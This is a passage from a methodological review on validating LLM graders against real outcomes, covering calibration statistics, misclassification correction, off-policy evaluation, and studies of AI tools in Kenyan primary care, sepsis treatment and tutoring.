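A subtler failure occurred on a set of programming problems, where the outcome was whether the code passed its tests. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065. The grader apparently scored its own work too high, and a developer who tests an assistant with the same model that wrote the advice should expect a similar bias.

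Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per system. That may be enough for ratings like GPT-5's, which had a standard deviation of 0.23 in Sood's sample. Recovery is a yes-or-no outcome, and its residuals in the clinic's data have a standard deviation of about 0.44. The 95% interval for the mean residual is therefore ±6 percentage points with 200 outcomes and ±12 with 50. A calibration that is 5 points too optimistic would pass the check more often than not with either sample size. Detecting that error 80% of the time takes about 600 outcomes.

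A test that is easier to pass with a small sample is a poor safeguard. It would be better to fix a tolerable error in advance, say 3 points, and accept the calibration only if the whole interval for the mean residual lies within that distance of zero. In the clinic's case, that takes more than 800 outcomes, which is enough for the team to average the new system's outcomes and ignore the grader. The test is worth running mainly when the team plans to reuse the curve for later versions of the system or wants to judge the grader itself.

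### Errors that cancel

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel to give a mean residual of zero. Suppose half the cases are mild and half severe, and that under the new assistant recovery is 8 points better than predicted in mild cases and 8 points worse in severe ones. The mean residual is zero, so the calibration passes. But a clinic that used it to forecast recovery in severe cases would get forecasts 8 points too high, and if the share of severe cases later rose to 80%, the forecast for all cases would be 4.8 points too high.

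Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this limit and recommend testing important subgroups separately and checking the average residual in each tenth of the score range. Each subgroup needs its own outcomes. Four groups at 600 each would require 2,400 outcomes, so a team has to decide beforehand which groups matter most. A clinic could reasonably choose severe cases and patients whose notes are in a second language.

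A pass also applies only to the system tested. Choosing the best of four replies by score creates a new policy whose replies contain more of whatever the grader overrates, so the curve may fail for that policy even after passing for the original. The curve can also fail for an unchanged system if the provider updates the grader's model or common illnesses change with the season. Landesberg and Narayan therefore advise repeating the test on fresh outcomes from time to time.

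### Correcting pass-or-fail verdicts

Some graders only pass or fail a reply. If the reference is also yes or no, the team can use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the grader's sensitivity q₁, the share of good replies it passes, and its specificity q₀, the share of bad replies it fails. If p is the share of all replies that pass, the estimated share of good ones is

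$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For example, suppose a grader passes 80% of good replies and fails 70% of bad ones. If it passes 62% of a system's replies, then (0.62 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 64%, are good. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the pass rate. If the clinic counts a score of 7 or more as a pass, 52% of the replies followed by recovery pass, compared with 44% of the others. J is then 0.09, and an error of 1 percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of 11 points in the estimate.

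Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen estimate with prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the grader's average error on labelled replies from its average verdict. They prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise in large samples unless the grader is perfect. The most precise estimator has the same form as the corrected estimator above.

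Another test of the methods used human votes between pairs of chatbots and treated 10% of the votes as known. In the worst cases, intervals from the graders' raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. Intervals from the efficient methods contained it close to the intended 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. But each pair had fewer than 50 known votes, and a plain average of that many votes has a 90% interval about 0.25 wide. The graders, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore seem to have added little or no information beyond the known votes.

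Landesberg and Narayan likewise found continuous calibration far more precise than misclassification correction on 9,999 preference pairs, with intervals a ninth as wide. But misclassification correction was clearly more robust in a case where 30% of the calibration labels were positive and about 51% of the test labels were. Their own method's estimate was 0.14 too low, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which corrects for misclassification, had almost no bias.

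The two methods give different results because calibration uses the probability that a reply is good given the grader's verdict, while Rogan–Gladen uses the probability of each verdict given whether the reply is good. Suppose the grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% is calibrated on replies of which 30% are good. Of the replies it passes, 53% are good, and of those it fails, 11% are. On a new system whose replies are good half the time, the grader passes 55%, so the calibrated estimate is 0.55 × 53% + 0.45 × 11%, or about 34%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common good replies are, so Rogan–Gladen gives (0.55 + 0.70 − 1)/0.50, the correct 50%.

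This advantage probably doesn't extend to patients' outcomes. A disease causes a positive test, and an answer's correctness can determine a grader's verdict, but a child's recovery doesn't affect the score of a reply written two weeks earlier. Suppose a clinic starts to see milder cases, and recovery rises from 70% to 80% while the quality of the replies stays the same. The grader passes the same share of replies, so the formula still returns 70%. Recording severity and including it in the calibration handles this kind of shift better.

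Even for correctness, the grader's error rates have to be the same for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of rates for two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%, and the grader passes 80% of correct answers from both. It also passes 30% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, because B writes more persuasively. The pass rates are then 60% for A and 66.5% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 73%, so B appears 13 points better than A although it is actually 5 points worse.

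Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the interval excluded the correct sign. One grader's J on those questions was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. He recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its interval. The difference must be near zero to use the same error rates for both models, but a difference near zero doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In the example, J is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the team would have seen a warning sign if it had labelled answers from both.

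### Outcomes exist only for advice someone received

All these methods assume that someone can label the new system's replies. This is easy when the labels are ratings, because the new system can answer old prompts and an expert or a larger model can judge the answers. But a patient's or pupil's outcome exists only for the advice that the person, or their clinician or teacher, actually received. A new assistant can write 2,000 replies to old prompts in an afternoon, and the grader can score them all, but there are no outcomes to compare those scores with.

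Pairing a new reply's score with the outcome already on file doesn't test the calibration on the new system, because that outcome followed the old reply. Suppose the old replies scored 6 and the new ones score 8, so the curve predicts recovery rates of 72.5% and 85%. The file shows 72.5% recovery, and subtracting the 85% prediction gives a "residual" of −12.5 points for the new system. That figure would be the same whether the new advice cured every child or none, since no child in the file received it.

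The log can supply a valid transport test if it overlaps with the new policy. The analyst then weights each held-out residual by its importance weight:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\left(Y_i - \hat f^{(-i)}(S_i,X_i)\right)$$

This works for best-of-4 selection from the model that wrote the log, where no weight exceeds 4. It generally fails for a new model that writes its own replies, because the weights collapse when computed on whole replies, as they did in the Arena benchmark.

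The transport test for such a system needs at least a small deployment. The clinic could give the new assistant a random share of its cases, follow them for 14 days, and compare recoveries with the forecast. It can do some checks before involving any patients. It can score fresh replies and measure what share of the scores falls outside the calibrated range. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% as a warning. Clinicians can also read a sample of the replies for dangerous advice. If the new assistant often scores 9 and the old one never scored above 8, the calibration curve isn't based on any replies with scores that high, so the clinic should make sure the deployment includes enough of them.

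## Clinical decision support

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has twice compared care with and without AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work during patient visits. Whenever a clinician moves on from a field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

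### Better ratings, uncertain benefit

The first comparison, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool, which meant avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

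The team, which included staff of Penda and OpenAI, also had language models rate visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger improvement than the physicians' ratings, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. GPT-4.1 may have caught errors that the physicians missed. It may also favor the same features in a record as GPT-4o, whose feedback the clinicians had used to revise their records. Comparing the two sets of ratings can't show whether either explanation is right, because both sets are based on the record rather than on what happened to the patient.

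The second comparison was a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Experts who did not know whether the officer had the tool decided which events counted.

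| Measure | Adjusted odds ratio, with the tool against without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better-rated diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Better-rated treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Better-rated notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The experts clearly preferred the records that officers wrote with the tool. The result for treatment failure is less clear. The adjusted odds ratio favours the tool, but the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%).

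### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08. The adjusted figure of 0.77 comes from a model that accounts for differences between facilities and between officers. Because Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers rather than patients, the two patient groups were spread unevenly across facilities. The Zimmerman facility saw 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, while Pipeline saw 2% of the tool group and 13% of the others.

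An uneven spread of patients across facilities can reverse a result, just as severity did among the children with a cough. If the tool's patients more often attend facilities where failure is common, the tool can look harmful overall even if it prevents failures at every facility.

This probably happened in the trial, though the imbalance would have to be fairly large. The two odds ratios differ by a factor of 1.4, so the patients in the tool group must have been at facilities, or with officers, where failure was about 40% more likely to begin with. Differences between officers could account for part of this. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each on average, so one officer with ten failures would noticeably change their group's total.

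The adjusted figure was the trial's primary result and is the better estimate, but its interval is still consistent with no effect. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 facilities favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be, because their model pulls each facility's estimate towards the common one.

### What the trial implies about the ratings

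Expert ratings improved in the trial without a clear change in the failure rate. This doesn't show that the ratings fail to predict outcomes, because better-rated care may prevent very few failures. Suppose the tool improved treatment in 10% of visits, and each improvement halved a 2% risk of failure. Failures would then fall by 1 per 1,000 patients. The trial's interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more, so it is compatible with that benefit and with none.

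Alastair Denniston, a co-author, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that resolve on their own, so even much better reasoning may hardly change outcomes. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospitalisation or death.

The ratings were also based on records rather than the treatment patients received. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a treatment plan could read better even if the patient received the same drugs. Among feverish patients, correct antibiotic use was similar with and without the tool (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55), but this comparison included few patients.

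A clear fall in failures would not have validated the ratings either, because the tool might have helped by reminding officers to take a temperature, whatever the quality of its advice. The trial provides only one comparison, between two ways of working, for testing the ranking claim. Testing a grader of advice requires scores and outcomes for the same visits, and advice that varies for reasons unrelated to the patient or the clinician.

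### Alerts that clinicians partly followed

Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly safe and appropriate in 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to any degree in only 4.2%. But the officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%.

Low uptake weakens the link between good advice and outcomes. If following an alert in full lowers a patient's risk of failure by 1 percentage point, and following it in part does nothing, sending the alert lowers the risk by about 0.2 points on average. If following it in part has half the full effect, the average is 0.48 points. A log that records only "partly followed" can't show which figure is closer. An officer may receive an alert to repeat a temperature reading, stop an antibiotic and refer the child to hospital, and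 do only the first. A log for testing a grader should therefore record uptake for each recommended action. Otherwise a rubric that rewards completeness will give credit for recommendations that nobody carried out.

The experts judged 716 (71.6%) of the officers' decisions about following the advice to be unjustified. The officers followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the decisions judged unjustified must have involved partial following. The officers may have neglected good advice, but they had also examined the patients, and some may have had reasons they never typed.

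The trial's random assignment could serve as an instrument for following the alerts, but the resulting estimate would compare AI Consult with no tool, which doesn't test a grader. The 1,000 ratings would be a weak test of one, because nearly 92% are in the top two categories and so hardly distinguish one alert from another.

### Confounders in clinical records

Severity is the obvious confounder in alert logs, because a red alert is more likely when the patient is seriously ill. But a red alert can also mean that the clinician left something out. Penda wrote its instructions so that missing vital signs would trigger one. Regardless of the advice, then, patients with red alerts may do badly because they are sicker or because their clinician is less careful.

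Clinicians also learn from the tool. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits whose initial output was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because clinicians had learned to avoid the alerts. An alert about one patient can improve the care of the next, which breaks the assumption that advice in one case doesn't affect another. Learning also changes which visits enter the log, because fast learners stop triggering red alerts and later alerts come increasingly from slow learners. An analyst who compares early alerts with late ones might therefore conclude that the advice has got worse.

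The clinician's skill also affects the AI's advice, because the clinician's notes are the prompt. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model worked on each case first without suggestions, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and then with a misleading list that lacked the true diagnosis.

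The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when given the expert's list, and 5.4 points less often when given the misleading one. With the misleading list, GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, included it 29.8 points less often. It also repeated about 90% of the misleading suggestions that raters thought could cause severe harm, even though it was instructed to do its own analysis. These were rare and difficult cases, so the figures may not apply to coughs and fevers in Nairobi, but the suggestions a model is given would probably influence its answers there too.

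Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement is copying, since the expert's list contained the right answer. Copying can also mislead a test of a grader. Suppose a skilled clinician types the right diagnosis, the model repeats it, the grader gives the reply a high score, and the patient recovers. The score predicts recovery, but the advice told the clinician nothing new. Comparing replies to the same prompt removes this error because the clinician's notes are the same for every reply.

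Loss to follow-up matters more when the outcome is rare. The trial lost only 90 patients, about 1%, but 61 were in the tool group and 29 in the other. If all of them had treatment failures, the raw rates would be 3.4% with the tool and 2.6% without it. If only the lost patients in the group without the tool had failures, the rates would be 2.1% and 2.6%. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing 1% could change which group looks better. A patient who has died can't answer "are you feeling better?", so a log that uses this answer as its outcome has to count deaths as failures, not as missing values.

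Some outcomes also overlap with the rubric. The trial's definition of failure included inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses, which experts identify by judging the care. That is reasonable in a trial of a tool, but when testing a grader, a rubric that penalises inappropriate prescriptions will predict those failures partly because the rubric and the experts apply the same standard.

*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) distinguishes solving a patient's treatment problem from imitating clinicians, and gives the example of doctors who prescribe statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) by looking only at cholesterol. A model that imitates them does not account for whether patients go on to have heart attacks. Similarly, a rubric that rewards agreement with usual practice can produce very consistent scores that still repeat any mistakes in that practice.

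### The AI Clinician and its critics

Intensive care researchers met many of these problems before they used language models. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which used hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It grouped patients by physiology, then estimated how well those in each group did on each combination of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from results how to make a sequence of decisions.

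A program that picks the treatment with the best estimated result tends to pick treatments with too few records to verify the estimate. If only three similar patients received an unusual dose and all three survived, the dose looks excellent. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that this problem is harder to solve in medicine than with the simulated robots that gave reinforcement learning much of its success, because a simulated robot can try a new action to find out what happens. A program that learns from medical records has data only on the treatments clinicians chose, which cover only some of the possible combinations of patient and treatment.

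Some of the caution came from the AI Clinician's own developers. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) and a shorter comment, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines warn that AI can repeat bad practice if people use it improperly. Their stated aim was to help observational records inform care sooner, but in a "safe, risk-conscious manner".

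Choices that look like technical details can also matter. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* (2020) varied the design of a standard program for treating sepsis, in places where several options seemed reasonable, to see how sensitive the results were.

More recent figures show that off-policy evaluation can go badly wrong here. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* builds a policy similar to the AI Clinician and evaluates it on 500 patients from a hospital database. A policy's value ranges from −1 if every patient dies to +1 if every patient survives, with a small discount for longer stays.

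| Estimated value | Clinicians | Policy similar to the AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | +0.567 | +0.646 |
| Doubly robust | +0.667 | −0.517 |

The policy scored better than the clinicians under the outcome model but far worse under the doubly robust estimate, whose interval of −0.695 to +1.105 covers nearly every possible value. By the end of the patients' stays, one of the 500 patients carried almost all the weight. The paper cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues that had the same problem, with an effective sample size of 3.33 from 2,531 admissions.

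### A sepsis policy with exact probabilities

The same team wanted a language model whose treatment decisions they could evaluate without computing the probability of free text. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to imitate clinicians' decisions. Every four hours, it chooses one of five levels of vasopressor and one of five levels of fluid, for 25 possible actions, and writes its choice as two digits. The researchers allow only the five valid digits in each position and multiply the probability of the first digit by the probability of the second given the first. If the model gives vasopressor level 2 a probability of 40%, and fluid level 3 a probability of 50% after that, the combined action has a probability of exactly 20%.

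To improve on imitation, the model proposes eight actions, and a separate numerical model, the critic, picks one. The critic learned from patients' survival which actions tend to end well. This is best-of-N selection, and the probability of the final action a also has an exact formula. Let F(a) be the probability that a single proposal is ranked no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it is ranked lower. Then

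$$\pi(a) = F(a)^8 - F^-(a)^8$$

If the action the critic scores highest has a 20% chance of appearing in each of eight independent proposals, the system selects it with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. No such formula gives the probability that a free-text adviser will recommend a particular action.

The doubly robust estimate of the system's value was +0.881, a gain of 0.214 over the clinicians (interval 0.091 to 0.300). The outcome model alone gave a gain of 0.118. The rest came from the weighted correction, which had an effective sample size of 1.9 patients out of 500 by the end of the stay. The researchers had also capped 47% of the probability ratios.

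The death rate can be used to check whether such a gain is believable. On this scale, a rise of 0.214 corresponds to about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, ignoring the discount. Only 15.2% of the patients died, so the system would have had to prevent about 70% of the deaths just by changing the doses of two treatments. The paper says that its values are not estimates of changes in mortality, and they should not be taken as evidence that the system saves lives. At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the estimated gain was 0.058 and the interval included zero.

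Exact probabilities avoided the errors that come from recomputing text probabilities, but small differences from the clinicians still multiplied over about ten decisions per patient. Even a numerical model that only imitated clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5. This is less of a problem with an alert log if the analyst treats each visit as a single decision.

The critic is also a kind of grader, trained on outcomes instead of preferences. The team evaluated it using outcome models fitted separately but on the same training patients, a weakness that also applies to evaluations of other graders. If an unrecorded cause made a dose look beneficial in those patients' records, both the critic and the outcome models would overestimate its benefit.

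### Outcomes written by a language model

One response to poor overlap is to fill the gaps in the log with predictions. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye et al., 2025) used language models to predict what would have happened if hospital patients had received a different dose of potassium or sodium. The prompt described the patient four hours before treatment and listed the features identified as relevant in a clinical reference work. The models predicted the laboratory value after the alternative dose, and a fixed formula turned it into a reward between 0 and 1, with 1 for values in the normal range and less for values outside it. An outcome model was then trained on both the real outcomes and these predicted ones, called counterfactual annotations.

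The researchers measured the error by splitting the real patients into two groups. They used one as the log and the other as the target, whose average reward they knew. When the log contained patients on low doses and the target patients on high doses, annotations cut the typical error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When they split patients by sex, the two groups had received nearly the same treatment, so annotations could help little. The benefit levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium.

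Recovery would be much harder to predict than potassium, which responds to a dose within hours and in a well-understood way. Mandyam and colleagues list their reliance on a single laboratory value as a limitation. Their reward also drops only slightly when potassium is abnormal. A level 1 mEq/L below the normal range, a large shortfall, still gets 0.92, so even a poor prediction of the level may give nearly the right reward.

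Annotations are especially risky for testing a grader, because a model's opinion of the advice can enter the data as if it were an outcome. Imagine that detailed and brief advice both lead to recovery in 70% of cases, but a grader believes that the rates are 80% and 60%. An analyst has 200 real outcomes and adds 800 predictions from the grader, divided equally between the two kinds of advice. On average, the estimated benefit of detailed advice is

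$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 20 = 16 \text{ points}$$

More annotations would move the estimate closer to the grader's own figure of 20 points and narrow the interval. The test would then seem to support the grader more strongly, even though the advice it prefers helps nobody. Annotations from a different model help only to the extent that its mistakes are different from the grader's, and two models trained on similar medical text may well overrate the same kind of advice.

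If the log records the true probability that the logging policy gave each piece of advice, an analyst can safely use annotations that predict outcomes as the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate. The estimate is then right on average, even if the predictions came from the grader. For advice that the logging policy never gave, though, the estimate is just the prediction.

### A protocol for testing a rubric on alert logs

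Agweyu and colleagues plan to release de-identified data within a year of publication, including what clinicians typed, the advice and its colour, the patients' outcomes, and the experts' ratings of 2,000 cases. A team could score the alerts with a rubric like those in HealthBench and apply the within-prompt test, which compares the score of the alert the clinician saw with the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

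1. State the claim. Among red alerts for the same record, those with higher scores lead to fewer treatment failures when the tool sends them, whether or not the clinician follows them. Use only the first red alert of each visit, because the prompts for later ones depend on how the clinician reacted.
2. Define failure as an unplanned return with the same complaint, a transfer to more advanced care, or death within 14 days. Leave out missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which the rubric may judge by the same standard.
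3. Rebuild each prompt exactly as the model received it, without anything that the clinician typed later. Give the grader only this prompt and the alert.
4. Sample new replies from the same version of the model, with the same settings, until eight come out red, and score them. The colour is part of the model's output, so comparing a red alert with yellow replies would mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the pop-up.
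5. Subtract the average of the eight scores from the score of the alert that the clinician saw. Multiply the result by the patient's outcome (1 for failure, 0 otherwise) minus the risk predicted from the record. Average this over all alerts, and divide by the average variance of scores within a prompt.
6. Run two negative controls. Replace the outcome with hospital visits in the month before, then replace the alert with one of the new replies that nobody saw. Both results should be close to zero.
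7. Resample whole clinicians to get the interval, and repeat the analysis with the missing outcomes set to the best and worst cases.

Suppose the rubric has ten points, scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2% of patients have a treatment failure. In step 5, the average product is −0.0005. Dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives −0.002, so each additional point on the rubric prevents 2 failures per 1,000 alerts. With 170,000 alerts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 failures prevented per 1,000, and the rubric passes.

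Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability would take about 170,000 alerts. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so if 40% of them produce a red alert, collecting that many would take 14 months, with follow-up for every patient. The trial had 4,693 visits with the tool, of which perhaps 1,900 had a red alert. A test on that sample would probably miss any effect smaller than 19 failures per 1,000 for each rubric point, and the total failure rate was only about 20 per 1,000. The released data will be useful for checking the method, but they can't show whether a rubric predicts failures.

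Another difficulty is that AI Consult ran at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most probable word nearly every time. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, the model chooses the first 98% of the time at 0.1. Replies to the same prompt are then nearly identical, and so are their scores. If the standard deviation of those scores falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the test needs 25 times as many alerts, or more than four million. A clinic that wants to test its grader should therefore sample alerts at a higher temperature, with a check that blocks unsafe ones, and store the settings in the log.

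With more varied alerts, the team can first compare the record before and after each alert to measure uptake, which is much more common than failure. If clinicians fully follow about 20% of alerts, 2,000 alerts are enough to detect a change of about 5 percentage points in uptake per rubric point. At Penda's volume, that is five days of visits. Higher uptake would not prove that patients benefit, but if clinicians follow higher-scoring alerts less often, the team should find out why before starting a year of follow-up calls to patients.

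## Tutoring

A grader can be tested faster in tutoring than in a clinic, because pupils answer a question every few minutes, while few patients get worse. But a pupil who answers correctly with help may still fail an exam a month later, so testing a grader against those quick answers can lead to the wrong conclusion about it.

### From the next answer to a later test

Graders of tutoring may score a single question, hint or explanation, or a whole dialogue. Researchers often sort a tutor's messages into types, called moves. In *Tutor Move Taxonomy*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) place the moves that support learning on a scale, from prompting pupils to connect ideas or explain their reasoning, through hints, to giving the answer. Two experienced teachers who coded transcripts this way reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, which rose to 0.78 after they clarified the definitions. Most rubrics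 are written on the assumption that prompting is better than telling. Zhou and colleagues don't assume this, and plan to test it by linking moves to learning.

Whole dialogues are harder to score fairly because the student writes part of them. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) checked each dialogue for six teaching behaviours and credited any that occurred at least once. They note that this favours sessions with more turns, so a talkative student can raise the tutor's score.

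The outcomes form a ladder, from quick and easy to measure to slow and important.

| Outcome | When it arrives | What can produce it without lasting learning |
|---|---|---|
| The next answer is correct | Within minutes | The tutor gave the answer away |
| The pupil masters the topic, for example by passing a short quiz | At the end of the lesson | The pupil still remembers a method the tutor has just shown |
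| The pupil passes a later test without help | After weeks or months | Other lessons in between |

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two chatbots in high-school mathematics. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* describes three groups totalling nearly 1,000 students in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had neither chatbot.

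The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that students did 48% better in practice with GPT Base and 127% better with GPT Tutor than a control group without a chatbot. When the students later worked without access, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch".

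GPT Base therefore ranks above no chatbot on practice scores but below it on the later results, while GPT Tutor ranks above GPT Base on both. As with cholesterol, whether practice scores are a good surrogate depends on which treatments the analyst compares. Using AI also doesn't always harm later performance. Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which scores on a knowledge test rose after people studied and wrote with AI.

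The same conflict can appear within a rubric. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, analysed 10,235 submissions to a programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, where GPT-4 commented on each program that failed a test. GPT-4.1 graded the comments on eight criteria, such as whether they located the mistake and avoided revealing the answer. It also judged whether the student's next edit used the comment, and whether it did so correctly.

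Comments that met the criteria were more likely to influence the next edit, but for most criteria, students applied these comments correctly about as often as they did other comments. Students did better with comments that broke the criterion against revealing answers. With the older of two versions of the tutor, they correctly applied an average of 67.8% of the advice they used when the comment revealed the answer, and 50.9% when it didn't. With the newer version, the figures were 79.4% and 53.0%. Niousha and colleagues suggest that students were copying.

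An analyst who tested this criterion against the next edit might drop it from the rubric, although the trial in Turkey suggests that withholding answers can protect learning. The comparison may also be confounded, because nobody randomised which comments revealed the answer and the tutor may have revealed it more often on easier problems. GPT-4.1 judged both the comments and the edits, so its errors on the two may be related. The course's automatic tests of the code would be a more independent measure.

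### Tutor CoPilot

Tutor CoPilot is a tool for mathematics tutors who teach by text chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, each based on a teaching strategy. The tutor can then send one, edit it or ask for others. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the tool in a school district in the southern United States (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2025).

The researchers randomly assigned 900 tutors to have the tool or not, and 783 of them taught pupils in the study. The analysis in the November 2025 version covers 1,013 pupils and 4,136 sessions over about seven weeks. The main outcome was whether pupils passed the exit ticket, a short check at the end of a lesson that they must pass to move on. The pass rate was 62% without the tool and 66% with it. For tutors in the lowest third of the company's quality ratings, it was 56% without the tool and 65% with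 it.

These are effects of offering the tool, whether or not tutors used it. Wang and colleagues also used the random assignment as an instrument and estimated that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. Dividing the 4-point effect of offering the tool by 14 implies that tutors used it in about 29% of the sessions where they had it. The study found no significant effect on end-of-year test scores, but it was very unlikely to find one because pupils met a different tutor in many sessions, so most of them had only brief contact with the tool.

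To see how teaching changed, the team had GPT-4 label 3,000 messages, corrected the labels by hand, and trained smaller language models to classify the rest. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often, while tutors without it gave about 10% more generic encouragement, such as "That's a good try!"

Wang and colleagues point out that they measured the effect of offering the tool, not of using any strategy, so their result does not show that asking for explanations caused the higher pass rate. The tool may also have supplied clearer wording or a correct method the tutor had forgotten. Requests for explanation are unlikely to account for the whole gain, because they were rare. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and about 3% of them, or 1.75, asked for an explanation. An increase of 10% is one extra request in about six sessions. For these extra requests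 alone to produce a 4-point gain, each would have to raise the pupil's chance of passing by about 23 points.

The study also contains some evidence in favour of a rubric. For the company's quality ratings, people watched a sample of each tutor's sessions and scored them on an observation rubric. Without the tool, the lowest-rated third of tutors had a pass rate of 56%, so the others had a rate of about 65% if each third taught the same number of sessions. An algorithm matched tutors with pupils almost at random, so differences between pupils probably explain little of that gap. The ratings therefore seem useful for ranking tutors by their pupils' mastery, though highly rated tutors may just know more mathematics.

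### Trials that also measured teaching quality

Other trials have improved teaching, as measured by classifiers, without a detectable gain in learning. Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, gave randomly chosen volunteer tutors automated feedback on their teaching. The trial had 1,030 tutors and 7,443 learners preparing for the SAT, a US college admission test. Tutors who received feedback invited learners' ideas 8% more often and built on them 9% more often, and their learners explained their reasoning 15% more often.

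Practice-test scores did not improve. Individual learners' scores were an estimated 0.7 percentage points lower with feedback, and the standard error of 0.5 makes a gain of more than about 0.3 points unlikely. The teaching would still have scored higher on a rubric based on these moves. The moves could help if tutors used them more often, since the increase was only 1.4 invitations an hour and tutors did over 90% of the talking with or without feedback. Four weeks is also a short time, and many tutors in the second half of the trial never received some of the feedback.

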